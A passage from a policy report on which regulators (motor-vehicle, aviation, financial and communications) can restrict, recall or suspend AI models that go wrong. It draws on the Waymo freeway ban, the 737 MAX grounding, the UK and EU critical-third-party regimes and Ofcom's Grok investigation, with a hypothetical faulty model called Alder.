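Waymo also uses Gemini in a purely conversational role. According to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026), passengers can ask it to change the temperature or find a coffee shop, and it works "entirely independently" of the driving system. If it invented the history of a monument, NHTSA would have no reason to act. Waymo uses another generative model outside the car, in the Waymo World Model, which simulates driving (Waymo, 2026). A fault in the simulation could let a driving error through testing, but a recall would concern the driving error rather than the simulation.

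Carmakers elsewhere more often use general-purpose models for conversation. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have put ChatGPT into voice assistants, and Tesla has added xAI's Grok. Tesla's driving software is also a neural network, but it is not a general-purpose model because Tesla trains it for driving. Alpamayo, a family of open-weight driving models that Nvidia released in January 2026, is harder to classify. Nvidia built it on a broader model for reasoning about the physical world and expects carmakers to use it to train smaller models for their vehicles. In 2024, researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and Tsinghua University described a driving system that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models. These examples do not show how many cars on the road depend on general-purpose models to drive.

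Waymo's rivals increasingly use a single AI system for the whole driving task. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, considers this risky. He told Axios that even the best models hallucinate and that a car cannot hit "refresh" after a mistake (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but its own design limits how much depends on the vision-language model.

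Developers may also have less control over a model that drives than over a hosted assistant. Waymo's driving model has had further training and is part of Waymo's own system, so withdrawing the public version of Gemini would probably not switch it off. Waymo would have to change its own software to do that.

### Waymo's freeway ban

In November 2026, Waymo stopped its freeway service in California because a regulator ordered it to, and elsewhere by its own choice. Federal recalls followed.

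Waymo had already paused freeway rides nationwide in May after its cars entered construction zones, then filed a recall report in June describing more than a dozen incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Rides resumed gradually from late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

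The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November by restricting the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

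California's DMV has no authority outside the state, but Waymo paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and kept carrying passengers on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. The first covered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The second covered police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand, after a Waymo followed an officer's directions and then had a collision when something temporarily obstructed the officer. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed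 Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo finished the software update for manual traffic control on 6 November, before it filed the recall. It was still working on the freeway problem. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

| Action | Who decided | What it covered | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit restriction | California DMV | Driverless freeway operation in California | The DMV accepts evidence that the cars are safe |
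| Nationwide pause | Waymo | Passenger freeway rides in all its markets | Waymo decides, outside California |
| Vehicle recalls | Waymo, under its federal duty to report defects | The driving software throughout the fleet | Waymo provides a remedy, which NHTSA can investigate |

California could restrict Waymo's permit quickly and specifically because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate there. An ordinary carmaker has no such permit for the state to restrict after its cars are sold. The voluntary pause was broader but depended on Waymo's willingness to continue it. The freeway recall then made the pause harder to abandon, because Waymo had named removing freeway driving as its interim remedy.

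None of these actions was about Gemini. Waymo says it uses its Gemini-trained model for tasks that include recognising an officer's hand signals, but the public accounts do not attribute either recall to that model. Recall reports may not help outsiders find such a link. The June report lists the component as Waymo's entire "5th Generation Automated Driving System" and leaves the supplier's name blank. If a fault inherited from Gemini caused a crash, another company using Gemini might learn nothing useful from the recall.

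A recall may also fail to fix the fault. NHTSA has opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles because they kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after Waymo had installed its software fix. Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant software changes make such totals hard to interpret. The DMV did not need to settle such questions about overall safety before acting on a specific hazard.

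In the EU, authorities approve types of vehicle, and some systems and components, before sale, and they can order manufacturers to correct or recall dangerous ones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and lets ministers suspend the authorisation. A model's developer would have the entity's duties only if it became that entity, and a suspension would apply to vehicles rather than the model.

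### Grounding an aircraft

Aviation regulators have more control before a product enters service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The certificate holder, usually the manufacturer, must show that the design meets safety requirements and later report serious failures. Airlines need separate permission to operate, so a regulator can stop one airline without grounding every aircraft of the same model.

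If an aircraft has an unsafe condition that is likely to appear in others of the same design, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that may require operators to inspect or repair the aircraft or stop flying it. The certificate holder must develop any design change needed to make the aircraft safe. In the United States, directives can also cover engines, propellers and appliances, which include many onboard instruments.

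The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. An automated flight-control function had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020 and required new flight-control software, among other changes, before the aircraft could return to service. The order applied only to that certified design, covering American airlines' 737 MAX aircraft everywhere and foreign ones in US airspace.

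A regulator can order a change to a supplier's part without addressing the order to the supplier. In November 2025, EASA issued an emergency directive on a flight-control computer in Airbus A320-family aircraft. Thales made the computer, but the directive specified what the aircraft's operators had to replace, and Airbus supplied the technical instructions. An instrument maker can hold its own approval for the instrument, but a developer that only provides a model to that maker would not hold one.

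Alder could also affect safety without being on board an aircraft. Suppose a maintenance company used Alder to summarise repair instructions, and the summary left out the "not" in "do not reuse these bolts". The regulator could restrict the company's approval and order inspections of the aircraft it had repaired, but Alder would have no type certificate for the regulator to suspend.

### Learned software in aviation

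Conventional aviation software must do what its written requirements specify, and for the most critical functions engineers must be able to trace the code to those requirements. Tracing is difficult for a neural network because its behaviour comes from its parameters.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It proposes starting with lower-risk uses and drawing on existing safety methods where they fit. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it.

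EASA ranks AI systems by autonomy, from helping a person, to working with one, to acting with a high degree of autonomy. In November 2025 it published its first formal proposal for detailed AI standards. Applicants would have to define the conditions in which a system will operate, manage the quality of its training data, test what it has learned and give users suitable explanations. The proposal concentrates on the two lower levels. The EU AI Act leaves most high-risk requirements for aircraft to aviation law, so EASA will decide much of what they mean in practice.

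Both approaches are easier to apply to a small network trained for one task than to Alder. A company that wanted to put Alder in a cockpit would need evidence about training data it had never seen. It would also need to keep the approved version fixed, since significant changes to an aircraft's design require further approval. If Alder's developer refused to help with either, the company would probably have to choose another model.

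## Financial regulators: power over firms and some of their suppliers

A bank supervisor can tell a bank to stop using Alder without proving that Alder is defective. A licensed bank is responsible for the software it buys, so the supervisor can object to the bank's management if the bank cannot show that it tested its loan assistant properly. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can add requirements to a firm's permission to operate, immediately if necessary. The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and insurers. American bank agencies can issue cease-and-desist orders against "unsafe or unsound" practices.

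People might also notice the loan assistant's fault sooner than the triage tool's. American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. An applicant wrongly told that she missed a payment will probably complain.

Orders to the bank do not bind Alder's developer, but legislators have given financial regulators some power over suppliers. American bank agencies have had such powers since 1962, and the EU and the UK added theirs in the 2020s. Lawmakers were mostly worried that a company processing data for many banks would stop operating, so their laws are easier to apply to an outage than to a model that stays online and gives wrong answers.

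### How the UK designates a supplier

Parliament created the UK regime in 2023 by amending the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. Under section 312L, the Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party if it thinks a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to activities essential to the economy or the financial system, and the number and type of firms the supplier serves.

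The test is what would happen if firms lost the service, whatever technology it uses. A very good model might pass because banks had come to depend on it, while an unreliable one might fail because banks could easily manage without it. The supplier can also be based abroad, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*.

Designation usually starts with a recommendation from the Bank, the PRA or the FCA, although the Treasury can act without one. The Treasury must consult all three, notify the supplier and consider its response. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes three months for the supplier to make its case and up to three more for the decision. HM Treasury (2024) says that some cases may go faster. Even so, designation is poorly suited to dealing with a newly discovered fault, so the regulators need to have the developer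 under the regime before anything goes wrong.

### What the regulators can order

Once the Treasury has designated a supplier, the regulators can make rules for the services it provides to financial firms. Under the current rules, the supplier must manage risks to its important services, including risks from its own suppliers, and control changes to its systems. It must also report serious incidents to the regulators and to the firms affected. The regulators can demand documents, commission expert reports and appoint investigators. They can also demand information from other companies in the supplier's group.

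The strongest power, in section 312N, lets a regulator direct a critical third party to do something or to stop doing it. The regulator must consider the direction necessary or expedient for advancing one of its statutory objectives, such as financial stability or consumer protection. It must first consult the other two regulators. The direction can take effect immediately if the regulator reasonably thinks that is necessary, and the supplier can challenge it before a tribunal.

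If the Treasury had designated Alder's developer, the FCA could direct the developer to tell every British bank about the dropped "not", keep an older version of Alder available, or repair the fault. A repair would also reach the hospital and the telephone company, unless the developer kept a separate version for banks.

Read literally, section 312N could let the FCA direct the developer to withdraw Alder from everyone. On that reading it is the broadest power described so far, because, unlike the power to make rules, it is not limited to services to financial firms. The FCA would still have to explain how withdrawing Alder from hospitals and shopkeepers served its own objectives, and a tribunal might well reject the explanation. The regulators also interpret their role narrowly. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*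 (2026), they oversee only the resilience of a supplier's services to UK financial firms.

If a regulator gives a supplier a direction to reduce a threat to financial stability or the integrity of the financial system, the supplier is immune from claims for damages over what it does to comply, unless it acts in bad faith or a public authority's human-rights duties apply. This immunity makes it easier for the supplier to obey quickly. Without it, a developer that disabled part of Alder on the Bank's instructions would have to worry about lawsuits from customers whose products had stopped working.

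If a supplier breaks the rules or ignores a direction, the regulators can criticise it publicly or restrict its business with financial firms under section 312R. They can forbid the supplier to serve those firms, forbid the firms to use it, or set conditions on either. The restrictions can vary by service and firm, so a regulator could block new contracts while letting existing customers continue. Before publishing a notice of restrictions, the regulator must be satisfied that they will not threaten financial stability or confidence.

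That condition makes a complete ban difficult. The Treasury designates a supplier because losing its services could threaten financial stability, and a sudden ban would cause that loss. The regulators would probably have to phase in the ban while banks moved to other suppliers, which would do little to address an urgent fault. A restriction under section 312R also applies only to the financial sector, so hospitals and carmakers could keep using Alder.

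### Nine suppliers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic

The Treasury designated its first four critical third parties with effect from 13 July 2026. They were the Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud companies for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, along with Microsoft's Irish operating company and Oracle's British one. On 17 November it added five more: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) puts the total at nine. The listed BlackRock company is American, which confirms that the Treasury will designate suppliers incorporated in the United States.

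The House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked for more, recommending in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers. In April it criticised the Treasury for not committing to do so before the end of the year (Insurance Journal, 2026). The cloud companies came under the regime three months later. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed that decision and said there might come a time to consider specific AI firms, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026).

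There are reasonable arguments for waiting. Many firms use general-purpose models mainly for internal work that they could still do without them, though more slowly. The Bank of England, in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, distinguished current use of generative AI from use that would present a systemic risk, but expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. The Treasury also wants to keep the number of designations small.

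Waiting has a drawback, because the regulators would need time to learn how a developer tests and updates its models. From 18 March 2027, new reporting rules will require financial firms to tell regulators more about their suppliers. HSF Kramer expects those reports to help identify future candidates for designation. If many banks turn out to use Alder for lending, the case for designating its developer will be stronger.

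### Models sold through a designated cloud

The four cloud companies also sell access to general-purpose models. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models, Amazon offers Anthropic's, and Google offers both its own Gemini models and Anthropic's. A British bank may therefore get a model from a critical third party even though the Treasury has not designated that model's developer.

This does not automatically bring the model under close oversight. The Treasury designates a particular legal entity and tells it which services are material, and the more detailed rules apply to those services. Wraight reports that oversight covers only specific systemic services. The FCA's July announcement named the companies but did not list the services. A regulator might treat access to Alder as part of the host's cloud platform, or as an optional product that banks could easily do without.

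If access to Alder did count as a material service, the host would have to manage the risk that Alder fails or changes. The regulators could direct the host to warn banks before switching versions, or to stop serving Alder to them. But the host did not train the model and may be unable to fix it. Its duties under the regime concern resilience, and a service can keep running while it produces wrong loan summaries. The regulators could argue that a serious loss of accuracy makes the service unreliable, but they would have a much easier case if Alder went down for a day.

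The regulators can demand information from other companies in a designated supplier's group. Google's corporate group both trains Gemini and sells it through the cloud, so the regulators could ask the Google company that develops Gemini about a fault. This power does not cover an independent developer such as Anthropic, which is not part of a cloud company's group. The cloud designation also does not protect a bank that buys a model directly from a developer rather than through a designated cloud company.

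### The EU's last resort

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, also lets regulators oversee critical third parties. The EU's banking, securities and insurance authorities jointly decide which suppliers are critical. They consider the damage a large failure at the supplier would cause, how important the financial firms that use it are, whether those firms rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer.

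The lead overseer can inspect the supplier and demand information. If the supplier refuses, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. It can also recommend changes, for example to the supplier's security or subcontracting, but it cannot fine the supplier for rejecting them. Article 42 governs what happens after that, and suspension under Article 42(6) is the last step in a long process.

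| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Lead overseer | Recommends that the supplier deal with a risk |
| Reply | Supplier | Has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it will not |
| Warning | Financial supervisors | Tell the firms they supervise about the risk, which the firms must then take into account |
| Notice | A firm's supervisor | Tells a firm that has not dealt with the risk that a decision may follow within 60 days |
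| Consultation | A firm's supervisor | May consult the authorities responsible for the supplier's cybersecurity |
| Suspension | A firm's supervisor | As a last resort, orders financial firms to stop using all or part of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risk |

If necessary, the supervisor can go further and require firms to end their contracts with the supplier. It must first consider how serious the risk is and whether a suspension would itself endanger a firm's operations. It must also give firms time to adjust their contracts and carry out their exit plans.

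The suspension binds the financial firms. If the developer refused to repair Alder, a supervisor could order a French bank to disconnect its loan assistant, while a hospital could go on using the same model. The developer would have to cooperate with the bank during the disconnection but could continue to serve its other customers. This is a sector suspension, or a narrower suspension if only some of the EU's supervisors act. The lead overseer can issue a non-binding opinion encouraging them to act consistently.

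The procedure is much too slow for an emergency, but DORA also lets a supervisor order a financial firm to stop a practice that violates the regulation. If the bank had put Alder into its lending process without assessing the risk, its supervisor could act on that failure without waiting for the developer to answer a recommendation.

The EU's first list, published in November 2025, contained 19 critical third parties. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with telecommunications companies, data-centre operators and financial data suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. If the authorities added an American developer in a yearly update, the developer would have 12 months to establish a subsidiary in the EU. If it did not, financial firms could not use its services, so it would have a strong commercial reason to comply.

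### Bank suppliers in the United States

When a bank hires another company to perform services covered by the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, the bank's federal regulator may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The regulator is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, depending on the bank. The Act does not rely on a list of critical suppliers, so an agency might be able to examine Alder's developer because of a contract with a single small bank.

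The first difficulty is whether the Act covers the service. Congress wrote it with cheque sorting and posted statements in mind, and its list of covered services ends with "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Summarising loan applications fits that description quite well. Recommending whether to lend fits less clearly, though the agencies have long applied the Act to modern data processing. The Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia in 2019.

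The agency's authority is also limited to work done for banks. Examiners could ask how the developer tests updates to the model behind the loan assistant, and their findings might help other users. But the Act doesn't mention services for hospitals or telephone companies, so it would be a weak basis for halting the model for all users.

Examining a supplier is also easier than punishing one. Under banking law, an agency can bring an enforcement case against an independent contractor that knowingly or recklessly took part in a violation or an unsafe practice that harmed or was likely to harm a bank. A developer that did not know about the dropped "not" would have a good defence. Its defence would be weaker if examiners had told it about the fault and it had kept selling the same version for loan decisions.

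Suppliers have at least one direct duty. Under a rule that took effect in 2022, a supplier must notify its bank customers as soon as possible if a computer-security incident disrupts covered services for four hours or more, or is likely to. Alder's fault would probably not trigger the rule, because monitoring software would show the loan assistant working normally.

Consumer-finance law also gives the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau authority over suppliers that provide a material service to a lender in connection with a consumer product, including help with designing or operating it. The law excludes a company whose only involvement is selling a support service of a type generally offered to businesses. Alder's developer would rely on that exclusion, since it sells the same access to everyone. The argument would be weaker if the developer's engineers had helped the bank fine-tune Alder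 for lending.

Bank regulators can examine a bank's AI supplier without the supplier's consent, but the federal regulator of credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members, cannot do the same, even when a credit union uses the same model for the same loans. That regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, can examine a credit union's use of Alder, but it needs the developer's consent to examine the developer. It had temporary power to examine suppliers while institutions prepared their computers for the year 2000, but that power expired at the end of 2001. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended restoring the power, and it repeated the recommendation in a 2025 report on AI in finance.

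### The response to Claude Mythos

Financial regulators had an early test of their influence over AI developers in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Insurance Journal reported that Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open".

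Criminals with a model like Mythos could attack a bank that had never bought any AI, and no power over the bank's suppliers would prevent that. The British authorities therefore concentrated on the banks' defences. In a joint statement in May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms to repair flaws faster, consider automated defences, deal with computer systems that their makers no longer supported, and manage risks from suppliers and open-source software. The authorities described the statement as a reminder of existing messages and said they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

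*Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, July 2026) explained how such models could cause trouble even if nobody misused them. Anthropic said Mythos had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May. Firms and their suppliers have to check and repair flaws like these, often in systems that also run payments or customer accounts. A rushed repair could be faulty and cause an outage. Because many firms use the same software, they could make the same hurried change at about the same time.

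The Bank planned to put more weight on simultaneous failures at several firms in its cyber stress tests. It was also considering whether the most important systems need stronger means of recovery, such as the ability to rebuild from scratch in an isolated environment or a substitute kept ready to provide a minimum level of service. These are sensible precautions for a regulator that cannot control which models attackers will have. They should also help if a bank suddenly loses a model it depends on.

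Bailey was concerned about suppliers that might be too small to designate but still provide important services to several sectors. He also pointed out that banks depend on energy and telecommunications companies, whose resilience financial regulators do not supervise. The Bank was talking directly to AI developers and working with other countries, including through a G7 group on cybersecurity that it co-chairs with the US Treasury. Regulators can get useful warning from such talks, but they do not gain the power to delay a model's release or keep the model available.

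The limits of that influence became clearer in June, when a US export block disrupted access to Mythos and other models. *UK financial regulators' tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that British regulators then sharpened their public warnings about AI. They had to prepare for losing access to a model because of another country's decision.

### Risks that no single firm can see

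The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, who was about to leave the regulator, to review how AI might change personal finance by 2030. In July 2026, he concluded in *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills 2026) that the existing framework is sound but that supervising firms one by one cannot fully capture harm that spreads across the financial system.

Mills gives three reasons. An outage, a security breach or a decline in a model's quality could affect every firm that relies on it. Firms using similar models for lending or pricing might make similar decisions and withdraw from the same group of customers at once. Finally, regulators may not know how many firms share a model until something goes wrong. Each bank could carefully manage its own contract with Alder's developer and still be unable to see the combined exposure.

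The review describes five levels of autonomy, from a person using AI as a tool to an AI system acting within limits while a person watches. At the third level, AI recommends and a person decides, which is how the loan assistant works. Mills thinks safeguards at individual firms may become insufficient even at this level if many firms use the same model for similar tasks. The greater pressure comes at the fourth level, where AI prepares actions and a person only authorises them.

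Mills's judgement that the framework is sound applies mainly to the principles that make firms and named senior managers responsible for results, whatever technology they use. Respondents to the review wanted those principles explained, not replaced. Their support is good evidence that the framework works for allocating responsibility, but weaker evidence that it can deal with a shared fault, which no single firm can detect or repair. Mills accepts that regulators may lack the tools to deal with harm across the system, and asks the FCA to consider seeking new powers and stronger coordination.

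### Financial advice from a chatbot

Around 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, according to research for the Mills Review. Only 9% of consumers use traditional advice. The review found that many people did not realise they might have little or no formal recourse if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad advice.

The FCA regulates activities, whatever kind of company carries them out. A company generally needs the FCA's authorisation if, by way of business, it carries out a specified activity involving a specified financial product. Making personal recommendations about investments can count as a specified activity, but giving general information does not. This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a leaflet or a human adviser, because a chatbot can begin by explaining what a pension is and, after a few questions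 about the user's age and savings, produce something close to a recommendation.

The FCA's published position is that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. The solicitor Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, while acknowledging real legal complications. Authorised firms also complained to the Mills Review that they could not offer similarly personalised help, although unregulated AI platforms could influence customers in much the same way. The firms have a commercial interest in this complaint, but the difference in treatment is real. Medicine has a similar difference, since a specialised symptom checker may need authorisation and a general chatbot may not.

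If the FCA changed its position, it could act against the developer directly. Carrying out a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption is a criminal offence, and the FCA can ask a court for an injunction. The developer might then apply for authorisation or make its chatbot refuse to give UK users personal recommendations. Either response would resolve the breach while the model stayed in use. The bank's loan assistant would be unaffected, because summarising an application for a loan officer is not investment advice to a customer.

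Mills recommended that the FCA examine how people use general-purpose models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and whether its rules still cover the companies that influence those decisions. The timetable is ambiguous because Mills asks the FCA in one passage to consider conducting the review within three to six months, and in another to finish it within that time. Six months from July 2026 is January 2027. The FCA's board and executive decide whether to follow the recommendation, and they could then amend the regulator's guidance or leave it unchanged. Only the Treasury can change the FCA's regulatory perimeter.

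## Communications regulators: power over networks and online services

Every request to Alder travels over a telecommunications network. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has strong powers over the companies that carry this traffic but few over the online services that receive it. Ofcom, the British regulator, also supervises telephone companies, and the Online Safety Act 2023 gave it authority over some online services. The Act's limits became clear in January 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children.

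### What the FCC regulates

The Communications Act of 1934 gives the FCC authority over interstate communication by wire and radio. The agency licenses radio frequencies and sets the rules for approving phones, routers and other radio equipment before sale. It has the most power over common carriers, such as telephone companies, whose charges and practices must be "just and reasonable". In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC in a case about its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' location data, as Bode reports on the technology site Techdirt.

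Alder's developer is not a carrier. Since 1996 the Act has separated telecommunications services, which move a customer's information from place to place without changing it, from information services, which are exempt from the carrier rules. An information service offers a "capability for generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" information over a network, and a hosted language model fits that description fairly well. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that even broadband internet access is an information service. If the FCC cannot treat the connection as a carrier service, it is unlikely to be able to treat a model reached through it as one.

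The agency could rely on its general authority over wire and radio, but courts allow this only when it supports a specific task that Congress has given the agency. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), an appeals court struck down a rule that would have required television sets to follow a copy-protection signal, because the FCC had no authority over what a set did after it received the broadcast. Alder also processes a request after the network has delivered it.

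Equipment approval would not easily solve this problem. The FCC checks devices mainly for radio interference, though it has also refused new approvals to Huawei and some other Chinese makers on national-security grounds. The agency might keep a particular phone off the market, but people could still use Alder on any other phone.

### AI-generated voices in telephone calls

The FCC has more control over telephone calls made with AI. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million for disguising where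 they came from, and a carrier that had put them on the network agreed to pay $1 million.

The FCC took no such action against the company whose software had cloned the voice, and the same would be true of Alder. If a salesman connected Alder to a speech program and called people without their consent, the FCC could fine him and make carriers block his calls, but this would not affect Alder's other customers. Switching to another model would not help him, because the rule applies to the call whichever model produced the voice.

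This control rests on the FCC's reading of a 1991 statute. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts hearing lawsuits under that statute need not accept the agency's interpretation. The FCC can also relax its own rules. In October 2026 it was considering a conservative group's request to loosen limits on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, before the midterm elections, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

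### The request for a federal AI standard

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at challenging or overriding state AI laws. The law firm Wiley explains in *White House Issues Executive Order to Promote National AI Policy Framework* (2025) that the order directed the FCC to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The FCC's deadline was 90 days after the Commerce Department published an evaluation of state laws, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

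Early in 2026, FCC chair Brendan Carr said the agency would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. In March, Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) still described the standard as potential, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted one since. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) describes an argument over federal override that was still going on in early December.

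The FCC would still need authority from Congress to impose a standard. Before the order, Carr had suggested using section 253 of the Communications Act, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). That section bars state and local rules that prohibit a company from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect. For example, the FCC might well be able to override a state law that forbade telephone companies to use AI for routing calls or finding network faults. It would need a much longer argument to justify a national standard for every AI developer under section 253.

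Attorneys general from 23 jurisdictions made this objection to the FCC. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* reports that their examples of state AI laws included rules on rent-setting, scams and automated decisions, and that they argued none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks. The attorneys general were defending their own states' laws, but they have the better argument on this point. They also have a helpful precedent in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), in which an appeals court rejected the FCC's blanket ban on state broadband rules because the agency itself had no authority to regulate in that area. The privacy group EPIC goes further, contending that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

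Even a valid standard would do little about a shared fault. The FCC might learn from a developer's report that Alder drops the word "not", but a reporting and disclosure rule would not let the agency order a repair or withdrawal. If the standard also displaced stronger state laws, the public could end up with less protection.

### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act covers three broad categories of service, which Ofcom (2026) set out in a statement on 3 February. User-to-user services let people share content with one another, as social networks do. Search services search several websites or databases. The third category is services that publish pornography, which must check users' ages. The Act does not cover a chatbot that does none of these things.

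The Act can also cover a chatbot but leave out much of what it produces. Ofcom gives the example of an image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, which the Act generally covers only if it is pornographic or if the user can share it with the chatbot's other users. The same would be true of text. If Alder looked up an answer on several websites, the answer might count as search content, but if it gave the same answer from its training, in a private conversation, the main safety duties would not apply.

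Parliament drafted these categories for social networks and search engines, and a chatbot falls within them only if its design happens to fit. The pornography rules do give Ofcom some authority over chatbots. It has investigated Novi, which offers an AI companion, over whether its age checks keep children away from pornographic content, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom probes AI companion chatbot over age checks*.

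### Grok on X and Grok on its own

xAI created Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, and offers it as a standalone service. The social network X, part of the same corporate group, has a version of the Grok model built in, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains. People were using the Grok account on X to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later.

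X is a user-to-user service, so Ofcom could ask whether the company had assessed the risk of illegal images spreading on its network, tried to prevent it, and removed the images quickly. But in its February statement, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by xAI's standalone chatbot. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the separate rule on age checks for pornography. Someone could therefore use the chatbot to make an illegal image in private without xAI breaching the Act's illegal-content duties, but X would have duties to deal with the image if that person posted it there.

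The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, opened its own investigation on the day of Ofcom's statement. The investigation covers both companies and includes Grok's development as well as its deployment. The office can therefore investigate further up the supply chain than Ofcom could, but only on questions about personal data.

X changed the tool in mid-January, before any regulator had ordered it to. The company said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the fix relied partly on geo-blocking, which restricts a feature by the user's location, and reportedly did not cover the Grok Assistant on X. On 15 January there were reports that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still make such images.

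The investigation has been slow. Ofcom scheduled tests of Grok on X for February and March, using its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X, but this had little to do with the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding that X broke the law.

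### What Parliament changed

Ministers announced in February that they would close the gap for chatbots by amending a bill already before Parliament, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). On 18 March, the House of Lords voted for a tougher measure that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and the final legislation took that approach.

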